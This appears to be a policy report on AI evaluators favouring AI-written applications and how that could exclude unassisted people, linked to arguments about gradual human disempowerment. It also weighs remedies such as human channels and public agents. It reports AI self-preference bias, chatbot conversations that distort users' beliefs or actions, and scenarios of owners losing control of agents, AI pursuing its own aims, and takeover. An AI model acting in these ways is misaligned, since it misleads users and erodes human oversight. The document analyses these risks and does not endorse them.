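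Talenteria's changes since Privacy International tested its platform may have reduced the advantage of AI-written CVs, but they are not evidence that the company was trying to fix this bias or that it succeeded.

Researchers and journalists have also made the problem harder for employers to miss. Researchers who studied self-preference in hiring suggest that independent audits of hiring systems check for this bias, according to the University of Maryland (2026). In October, *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* (Clark, 2026) brought the issue to business readers.

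Pagan and colleagues expect publicity to lead to fixes, but nobody appears to have documented an employer that switched evaluators for this reason. Better evidence would be a vendor publishing how much its scores change when AI rewrites an application, or employers refusing to buy an evaluator without that figure.

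## Could the exclusion of unassisted people lead to a wider loss of human influence?

Exclusion could contribute to a wider loss of human influence, but by itself it only moves power from some people to others, because AI agents have human or corporate owners. Humans as a whole would lose influence only if the owners also lost control of their agents and couldn't get it back. Some evidence supports the early steps from Denise's lost contracts to that outcome, but almost none supports the later ones.

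### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to AI catastrophe called gradual disempowerment. It is slower than the sudden takeover by a power-seeking system that many accounts involve. The paper starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. An employer needs Denise's work, a shop needs her money, and a government needs her taxes and her consent.

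This gives her two kinds of influence. She has explicit control when she votes or takes her business elsewhere. She also has implicit influence because the government depends on its citizens. Even a government that did not care about them would run short of workers and revenue if it let them go hungry.

Both could weaken as AI takes over people's work and thinking. Denise would still have a vote, but the politicians she elected might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. If most tax revenue came from companies with few employees, the government would also lose less by neglecting her.

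Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from automation could pay for content that praises it. Voters who saw that content might accept looser rules, which would allow more automation. The paper warns that people could lose their influence permanently, and counts that as an existential catastrophe.

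Rob Wiblin, who interviewed co-author David Duvenaud for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, adds that liberal democracy emerged only around the Industrial Revolution, and that this was probably not a coincidence. If governments began to share power when they needed their citizens more, they might stop when they need them less. This argument is about incentives and includes no estimate of how quickly people would lose influence.

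### From lost contracts to institutions built for agents

Jan Kulveit also worked on *AI-AI Bias*, but that paper's argument starts with biased choices, while the other starts with AI replacing people. Connecting the two arguments takes four steps.

| Step | What it might mean for Denise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contracts and audiences reduce income and voice | She has fewer clients, and fewer people find her guide | Experiments have measured the preference but not lasting losses |
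| People delegate to regain what they lost | An agent bids for work and writes for her | Many people use writing help, but few seem to hand over whole decisions |
| Delegated choices drift from what people would have chosen | The agent accepts a client she would have refused | A small share of real conversations show signs of drift |
| Institutions adapt to agents and stop serving people directly | Her council closes its phone line | Mostly conjecture |

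The first step is that people who lose income can also lose influence. With less money, Denise gives shops less reason to cater to her and can donate less to a political campaign. If a search system ranks a copy above her guide, she also loses readers who might have listened to her on other subjects. No experiment on AI-favoring bias has followed people for long enough to observe these effects.

Most of the evidence on the second step concerns AI assistance. Most Freelancer.com workers with access to the site's AI tool tried it but still applied for the jobs themselves, and few participants in the chip-trading experiment preferred the AI that traded for them.

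The fourth step could happen without any hostility to people. Suppose a council's phone line costs £200,000 a year and takes 100,000 calls, or £2 per call. If agents take over most of the contact and only 5,000 calls remain, each call costs £40, and the council has a reason to close the line.

At present, many companies are keeping out AI agents rather than unassisted people. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity. Some public services have made access harder after surges of AI-written requests, but they were trying to limit demand, not to replace human visitors with agents.

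### Do delegated choices drift?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for drift in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- the person's value judgments don't reflect their own values, or
- the person's actions don't fit those values.

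Under this definition, neither using AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. If a chatbot writes Denise's complaint and makes the points she wanted, she is still in charge. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to save a forest but is too busy to comment on a plan to clear it. If an AI drafts the comment and misstates their position, they still hold the same view, but their action no longer expresses it.

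A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which Claude models graded from none to severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
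| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | None detected | None detected |

The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked the AI for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and appeared to send them almost unchanged. A few users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

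The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. Grading errors could also push the figures up or down. More than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the AI could confuse "moderate" with "severe" and still count as close.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage drift that people enjoy at the time and regret later.

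This is evidence that drift happens, but not that exclusion causes it. The study didn't examine why people used Claude, and the riskiest conversations were about private life rather than bids or job applications. Two of the four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Position*, although the low rates they found do little to support that paper's argument.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how drift could spread through the economy. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with autonomous agents. If those teams win work because they are faster, but what they produce no longer reflects their members' values, more and more of the economy's output could reflect values that the people producing it don't hold.

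Drift would have a larger effect if it went in the same direction for everyone. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. Advice with that bias could lead many people to train for AI jobs and put their savings into AI, and their individual mistakes would add up instead of canceling out. But the experiment tested only the models' answers, not what people did with them.

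### Who would lose power to whom?

Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people could use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else. Excluding unassisted people is a milder shift in power of the same kind, and it can happen without anyone planning it. The table uses invented figures to show who controls a country's spending at each stage.

| Stage | Unassisted people | AI users and owners | No human in effective control |
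|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| After exclusion | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| After owners lose control | 5% | 35% | 60% |

Unassisted people suffer most of their loss in the second row, while humans still control everything. Even agents that traded only with one another would belong in that row, as long as shareholders could redirect them and spend the profits.

Owners could lose control of their AI agents even if no agent disobeys. A housing office's AI might faithfully pursue the office's target for closing cases in a way that neither the tenants nor the minister in charge wanted. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that checks every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

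The loss would also have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet that definition, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In the housing office, a practical test would be whether the staff could switch the AI off and still house people.

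Exclusion might make lost human influence harder to recover, because people who refuse to use AI may also be the most reluctant to give it more authority. If they have less money, fewer readers and fewer senior jobs, the decision about how much authority to give AI falls to people who trust it more, as the simulated boards did when they approved every flawed proposal to let it make executive decisions. Nobody has tested whether this happens in real organizations.

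### Would human owners stay in control?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a strong case that humans would keep their influence. If AI ended human wages but earned none itself, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. People would also still buy the films and news AI produced, so their tastes would keep shaping culture.

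On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The essay's guess is that, if developers solved the technical problem of aligning AI, all humans losing power would be a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

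One reply is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud gives the example of kings who once owned everything but ended up as figureheads. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The example has a weakness, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

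Another reply is that property may not keep working as it does now. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* criticizes economists for assuming that society will keep its basic structure after AI can do nearly all human work. Shareholders can collect dividends only while a state enforces their claims, so treating those dividends as guaranteed assumes part of what is in dispute.

Culture could also weaken owners' control, since it shapes what they want. A shareholder whom AI-made content had persuaded to give AI more freedom would not want to use the power their shares gave them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that people harmed by such content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

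The essay also describes how everyone might lose influence. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies, people come to accept AI spending some resources on its own aims. Those who object start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. This resembles the exclusion of unassisted people, but the objectors fall behind because they use AI less rather than because an evaluator rates their prose lower. The essay treats this outcome as possible rather than likely.

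The ownership objection is therefore a fairly convincing reason to doubt that all humans would lose power, but it should give Denise little reassurance. She has few investments, so she would lose most of her influence whether it went to a few shareholders or to no one.

### Would people stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence treat society as passive and include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people interpret what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the EU's stronger protection for workers may help it absorb the shock, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

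However, unassisted people may be unusually hard to organize. Denise doesn't know that an evaluator marked down her prose, and she has never met the others it rejected. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. But Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were. Public anger also depends more on what people blame for their losses than on the true cause.

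*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects instead that individuals have always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies rarely unite in that way. It adds that AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude either, so checks and balances should survive.

This is a good answer to the worry that AI systems might conspire, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a conspiracy. A thousand rival companies could each replace their bookkeepers with AI to save money, and Denise would lose her work without any of them cooperating. Competition between the companies might even speed this up.

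*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a slow process leaves time to respond. However, people would need to act while they still had enough influence to succeed. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that a government that suppressed a revolt might entrench the existing order. Judging by history, people are likely to resist, but the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

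### Could agents give ordinary people more power?

Pattison and colleagues expect agents that serve their users faithfully to shift power away from platforms. People put up with many online harms because fighting them alone takes too long, but an agent could move Denise's business to another marketplace in minutes, or find 500 other sellers with the same unfair charge and organize a joint complaint. Pattison and colleagues see platforms' attempts to block agents as the main obstacle, though they also warn that groups of agents could collude or fail together.

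If they are right, delegation could increase the influence of ordinary people as a whole, contrary to the second and third steps of the link. It would do little for people who stay unassisted, except when a joint complaint won a change for everyone. The effect also depends on whom the agent serves. An agent supplied by a marketplace, for example, might be less likely to recommend leaving that marketplace.

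### Does the scenario need a bias?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without an AI-favoring bias. If AI agents did better work for less money, even fair evaluators would choose them, and people would lose the influence that comes from being needed.

A bias would mainly make the change come sooner. Suppose evaluators give AI agents a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, and AI bookkeeping improves relative to Denise's by 0.4 standard deviations a year. Agents would then start to beat her six months earlier than they should. If AI improved by only 0.05 standard deviations a year, they would beat her four years too early. The faster AI improves, the less the bias matters. But in jobs where people would always have kept a slight advantage, it could exclude them permanently.

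The newer models in Bo and colleagues' betting experiment came closer to choosing purely on track record. An evaluator that did so would hire Denise while she had the better record and replace her once an agent had a better one.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If Denise loses contracts because of her prose, she can have a chatbot rewrite her bids. If agents do the whole job better, her AI-assisted neighbor will lose contracts as well, and removing the bias from every evaluator won't help either of them.

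## Would guaranteed human channels or publicly provided agents help?

Both would help some unassisted people, but neither would help all of them. A human channel lets people avoid or challenge an AI system, but only if the person who responds has the time and authority to act. A publicly provided agent would help people who can't get a good one, but would make things slightly worse for people who refuse to use AI. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy against AI-favoring bias, so most of the evidence comes from older services such as tax helplines and legal aid.

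### Three different rights

People who call for human channels may want any of three rights:

- **A right to reach a person.** Denise contacts the shop about her refund and can ask for an employee instead of a chatbot.
- **A right to human review.** Software rejects her job application, and she can ask a person to look at the decision again.
- **A right to apply without digital tools.** She can post a paper form to her council or hand it in at a counter.

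Having one of these rights doesn't guarantee the others. A shop may have a phone line whose staff can't override the software. A council may accept Denise's paper form but then scan it into the AI system that assesses everyone else's, so her writing gets the same low mark a week later.

### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 sets unusually detailed rules on reaching a person. It covers suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and transport, as well as large companies in other consumer markets. According to the text in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2025), these companies can't rely on automated answering alone, and:

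- A chatbot or phone menu must let the customer ask for a person at any point.
- Companies must answer 95% of those requests in under three minutes on average.
- A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If the transfer would take more than three minutes, the company can call back later that working day.
- A company can't hang up on customers because they have waited too long.
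- The company has to prove that it complied.

Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) notes that companies must also accept complaints by post and at any of their premises open to the public. Denise could therefore complain without AI or a computer.

The time limit may be looser than it sounds. If the average covers only the fastest 95% of requests, a company with 100 requests could answer 85 immediately and make ten people wait 27 minutes each and the other five even longer. The average for the fastest 95 would still be 2.8 minutes.

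Companies will need more staff to meet the target. They must also assess their service every year, pay an accredited auditor and publish the results, as the law firm Garrigues explains in *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*. Those results could eventually show how long people wait, but it is too early to judge the law by them. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). Its preamble gives companies six months to adapt, but the certification firm Kiwa gives the deadline as December 28, 2026, in *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

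The law protects customers, so it would help Denise with her refund if the shop were large enough. It would not help with her job application, because an applicant isn't the employer's customer. Nor would it make a stranger's shopping agent consider her desk. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US bill that two senators introduced in 2025, has the same gap. It would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and to transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request.

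### Human review in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to covering Denise's job application. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example.

The three exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

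The word "alone" leaves a large gap. If a recruiter looks at each score and makes a real decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the score puts Denise at a disadvantage. The EU's top court narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a screening vendor whose scores employers rarely question. But an applicant can't contest a score she doesn't know about, and the ICO found that many British employers didn't recognize their own decisions as automated.

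In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this weakens a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seemed to resist. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says an early compromise text from their governments appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

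The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the EU adopts a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

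The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's limits on automated decisions, allowing most of them as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. This makes human review more important, because the law now does less to keep a person involved from the start.

### Applying without digital tools

Spain also gives individuals a general right to deal with public authorities offline, under a 2015 law. Companies and some professionals, such as notaries, must communicate with them electronically. A right like this protects people who can't use a website as well as those who avoid AI.

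Private services have needed public pressure to offer human contact. In 2022 a retired Spanish doctor, Carlos San Juan, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a campaign called "I'm old, not an idiot", which demanded face-to-face service from banks. The banks agreed to longer counter hours. Spain's 2025 law also requires financial firms to consider a customer's age, disability and digital skills when choosing which channels to offer. Its preamble notes that many Spanish towns have no bank branch and that older and poorer people tend to have weaker digital skills.

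In March 2024, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year, then dropped the plan a day later after a public outcry. The reversal suggests that people can defend a service while many of them still use it. If most callers had already switched to AI agents, fewer people might have protested.

### Do these channels work?

Even an open channel can take up a lot of people's time. Callers to HMRC waited an average of nearly 23 minutes in the first 11 months of the 2023–24 financial year, according to the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Someone who earns £15 an hour would lose nearly £6 of working time on hold, while a neighbor whose agent made the call might lose nothing.

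Few people use the right to appeal. For example, KFF, a health research group, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the treatment requests that US Medicare Advantage health plans refused. About 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Staff as well as software make decisions at these insurers. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the other refusals were not necessarily wrong as often, but many wrongful refusals could still go uncorrected.

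Suppose a biased evaluator wrongly rejects 100 unassisted applicants. If 12% of them ask for a review and reviewers correct 82% of those cases, about ten people get another chance and about 90 don't. Denise would probably be among the 90, because a rejection email gives her no reason to suspect that her prose counted against her.

The reviewer may also defer to the software. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require humans to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do the job those policies give them. A tired recruiter who sees a score of 41 out of 100 before opening Denise's CV is likely to look for reasons that justify the score.

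Employers could make review more effective by choosing which cases to review instead of waiting for appeals. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations for AI help displaced nine unassisted people. All nine were just below the cut-off, and the nine people who replaced them were just above it. About 70 applications fell within 0.2 standard deviations of the cut-off. If recruiters reread those 70 without seeing the scores, and judged them perfectly, they could correct every mistake. Real scores are noisier, so some good applicants would fall outside that band.

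### What would an equal channel require?

A human channel can disadvantage the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an employer with 100 interviews to offer receives 800 applications through its AI system and 200 through a human channel, and the two groups are equally good. The AI system fills 90 interviews in the first week, before recruiters have read the applications from the human channel.

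| Interviews set aside for the human channel | Chance through the AI system | Chance through the human channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 ÷ 800 = 11.3% | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
| 20 | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |

In the first row, someone reads Denise's application carefully, yet her chance is less than half that of someone who went through the AI system. To treat both groups equally, the employer has to reserve enough places for the human channel or wait until both channels have finished. A fixed share is fair only when the two groups are about equally good, so the employer would need to check this periodically.

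Outcomes are equal only if the two channels also match in money and time. If both approve the same refunds but one takes five minutes and the other three weeks, the longer wait is a gate tax on people who use the slower channel. A useful test would submit matched cases through both channels and compare approval rates, amounts paid, delays and hours of effort.

AI agents can use a human channel too. If Denise's neighbor has a voice agent that phones the council every day, Denise may wait behind it. Banning agents would hurt people who need one because of a disability. Pattison and colleagues compare blocking an authorized agent to blocking someone who makes decisions for a patient, since in both cases the person loses a way to exercise their rights. They accept some human-only spaces online, such as support groups, but only as exceptions with a concrete justification. A limit on calls per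 person would protect the line without anyone having to check whether the caller is a person or an agent.

Cost is the most serious obstacle. In the earlier example, the cost of each call to a council's phone line rose from £2 to £40 as people switched to agents. A legal guarantee would stop the council from closing the line but wouldn't make it cheaper. If five councils with 5,000 calls each shared one line of the same size, the cost would fall to £8 per call. The staff would also need access to each council's records and permission to change its decisions. Otherwise, they could only take messages.

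### What would a public agent be?

Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, a proposal to make access to AI agents a right of every citizen. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice concerns the distribution of goods, such as rights and income, that people need whatever their aims in life. An agent might be one of these goods because it could help with almost any aim. The proposal requires that everyone have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones or more of them.

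A government could provide this baseline by building and running an agent itself, paying for subscriptions to private ones, or funding a public model on which charities and companies could build. Sharp and colleagues leave open which option would work best and how good the baseline should be. They warn that a single state-backed provider could make it hard for people to switch and weaken competition, and note that governments have a mixed record of running digital services.

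Existing schemes provide parts of this. Switzerland's public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but a model can't book an appointment without software that connects it to the clinic. Estonia's AI Leap program began offering AI tools to about 20,000 secondary-school students and training their teachers the same year. In January 2026, the UK government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with help for jobseekers. None of these schemes gives every resident an agent that can apply, buy and bargain for them, and all are too recent to show whether public provision narrows gaps in jobs or income.

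The cost of publicly provided agents depends on what the free market doesn't already provide. Subscriptions at $20 a month for ten million adults would cost $2.4 billion a year before any bulk discount, and much of that money would go to people who already pay for AI or are content with a free chatbot. Public money might do more good if spent on connections to public services, support for less common languages and staff who can fix agents' mistakes.

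An agent also needs permission to act. A public agent couldn't list Denise's desk on a marketplace that blocks outside agents. Pattison and colleagues defend a general right to send an agent, and say their proposal is close to the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. They would also require agents to identify themselves. That could hurt users of a public agent, because a seller that recognized the agent might assume its user was poor or a weak bargainer. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where people can use a site anonymously, an agent should be able to prove it is authorized without naming its user.

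### What do tax filing and legal aid suggest?

Tax software offers an analogy for how many people might use publicly provided agents. The US government's Free File program relied on private companies to provide free software. About 70% of taxpayers were eligible, but fewer than one in 20 used it. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, paid $141 million in 2022 to settle claims by US states that it had steered people who qualified for free filing toward paid products. A government that subsidized private AI agents could face the same problem if providers earned more by persuading users to upgrade.

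The government then built its own tool, Direct File. About 140,000 people filed with it in a 12-state pilot in 2024, and nearly 300,000 did in 25 states in 2025. The government withdrew it before the 2026 filing season, so people who had relied on it had to find another way to file. Losing a public agent that handled job applications, bills and appointments would be much more disruptive.

Legal aid provides better evidence on quality. Philadelphia assigned about one in five poor murder defendants to public defenders, more or less at random, and the rest to private lawyers whom the court appointed and paid. James Anderson and Paul Heaton found that having a public defender cut the conviction rate for murder by 19% and expected time in prison by 24%. All of these defendants had a lawyer, so equal formal access did not produce equal results. Low pay for the private lawyers may have been one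 reason.

In a trial in a Massachusetts district court, all tenants facing eviction got instructions and help with forms, and a randomly chosen group was also offered full representation. About two-thirds of those offered representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A companion trial in a specialized housing court found no clear difference. Full representation may add less in courts that people without lawyers can already use easily.

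These cases involve human lawyers, so the figures don't predict how well AI agents would do. But they suggest that advice may be a poor substitute for representation when the other side has an expert, and that simplifying an institution's procedures can sometimes remove the need for either. Shortening a clinic's ten-page booking form to one page, for example, might help unassisted people more than providing a public agent to fill it in.

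Skill would still matter even if everyone had access to an agent. If results depend on how well people instruct their agents, as Imas and colleagues found in their bargaining experiment, a public service would need to include human help. Sharp and colleagues also suggest designing agents that explain their reasoning and build users' skills, so that people depend on them less. For Denise, such an agent might point out the missing detail in her application and let her write the sentence herself.

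Another possible response to unequal bargaining power, listed by Pattison and colleagues, is to match people whose agents have similar ability. This could work when neighbors trade used furniture. But Denise has to deal with her energy company even though its agent is better than hers. Strict matching could also limit users of a public agent to trading with one another, which would leave the sellers among them with fewer and possibly poorer buyers.

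### Whose side would it take?

A state-run agent could face a conflict of interest whenever its user had a dispute with the state. Suppose Denise receives a benefit and asks whether selling her desk affects it. A loyal adviser would explain the rule and, if it required her to report the sale, help her do so correctly. An agent controlled by the benefits office might alert the office before she understood the rule. It might also be slow to suggest an appeal, because successful appeals cost the office money.

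The state pays public defenders to oppose it in court. Their professional duty is to the defendant, and courts protect what a client tells them in confidence. A public agent would need similar legal protections, such as a duty of loyalty to its user, limits on what it shares with the government and an independent body to run it. Pattison and colleagues point to agency law, which already requires human agents to be loyal, careful and obedient to the person they represent.

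Private agents have conflicts of interest too, especially if they earn commission from sellers. Letting people choose among several independent, publicly funded agents would reduce the state's control and the risk of lock-in. But people with little experience would find it harder to choose well, and regulators would have to check every provider for the kind of steering that US states accused Intuit of.

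### Would universal access increase the pressure to use AI?

The adoption game from earlier can show who gains when a government gives everyone an agent. There are 20 places for 100 applicants, and an applicant with AI help gets 1.5 raffle tickets instead of one. Suppose 80 people already use AI, 15 want it but can't get it, and five refuse to use it.

| Group | Chance before public provision | With a public agent as good as private ones | With a weaker one, worth 1.25 tickets |
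|---|---|---|---|
| 80 existing users | 21.4% | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| 15 people who lacked access | 14.3% | 20.3% | 17.4% |
| 5 people who refuse | 14.3% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

A public agent as good as private help closes the gap for the 15 people who lacked access. A weaker one closes only half of it. The 80 existing users lose a little of their advantage, but if they can switch to an equally good free agent, each saves the £20 cost of private help and ends up about £9 better off. Taxpayers take over that cost.

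The five people who refuse do slightly worse in both cases. If a place is worth £1,000, each of them loses about £7 when the public agent is equally good. The greater danger for them is that institutions may stop catering for people without agents. Sharp and colleagues warn that such people will be at a disadvantage if public services start to be designed around agents. Once everyone can have a free agent, an employer or a council can more easily treat refusal as a personal choice that it need not accommodate.

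Providing agents to everyone would therefore make the pressure to delegate complete unless human channels remained open. The two remedies could support each other, because giving agents to the 15 people who want them leaves only five applications that need special handling. But a service for five people is easier to cut than one for 20, which is a reason to guarantee human channels in law before public agents are introduced.

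### Comparing the remedies

The argument for exclusion has five premises, and the remedies attack different ones.

| Remedy | What it changes in the argument | Who is still unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reach a person | Some mistakes get corrected | Job applicants, independent sellers and customers of firms outside the law |
| Right to human review | Some mistakes get corrected | People who don't know that software rejected them, or whose reviewer defers to it |
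| Right to apply without digital tools | People can enter the process without AI | People whose paper forms go to the same biased evaluator |
| Publicly provided agent | Fewer people lack AI help | People who refuse to use AI or can't check what an agent does |
| Evaluation that ignores style | AI-made material loses its unfair advantage | People whose rivals' agents search, reply or bargain better |
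| Limit on requests per person | Agents can't crowd out other users | People who face a biased evaluator |

The last two are cheaper and could start sooner. An employer could have software extract qualifications and experience into a standard form, then rank applicants on the forms instead of their prose. Staff would need to check a sample against the original CVs, because the software could miss facts in plainly written ones. Telling a model to ignore style has had mixed results in experiments. Limits on requests can reduce crowding but don't address bias.

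If evaluators can be made fair at low cost, the gate tax would disappear and the case for spending billions on writing help would be much weaker. A public agent would still be useful for finding benefits, handling paperwork and bargaining. Human channels would still matter for people who can't use any digital service, and for mistakes unrelated to style.

Private purchasing is the hardest case for all of these remedies. If a café's agent hires a bookkeeper who replied in seconds, Denise may never learn that it considered her. She was never the café's customer, so she has no decision to appeal or helpline to call. A public agent could reply to the café for her if she were willing to use one. Otherwise, she would depend on the café choosing an agent that waits for more than one quote.
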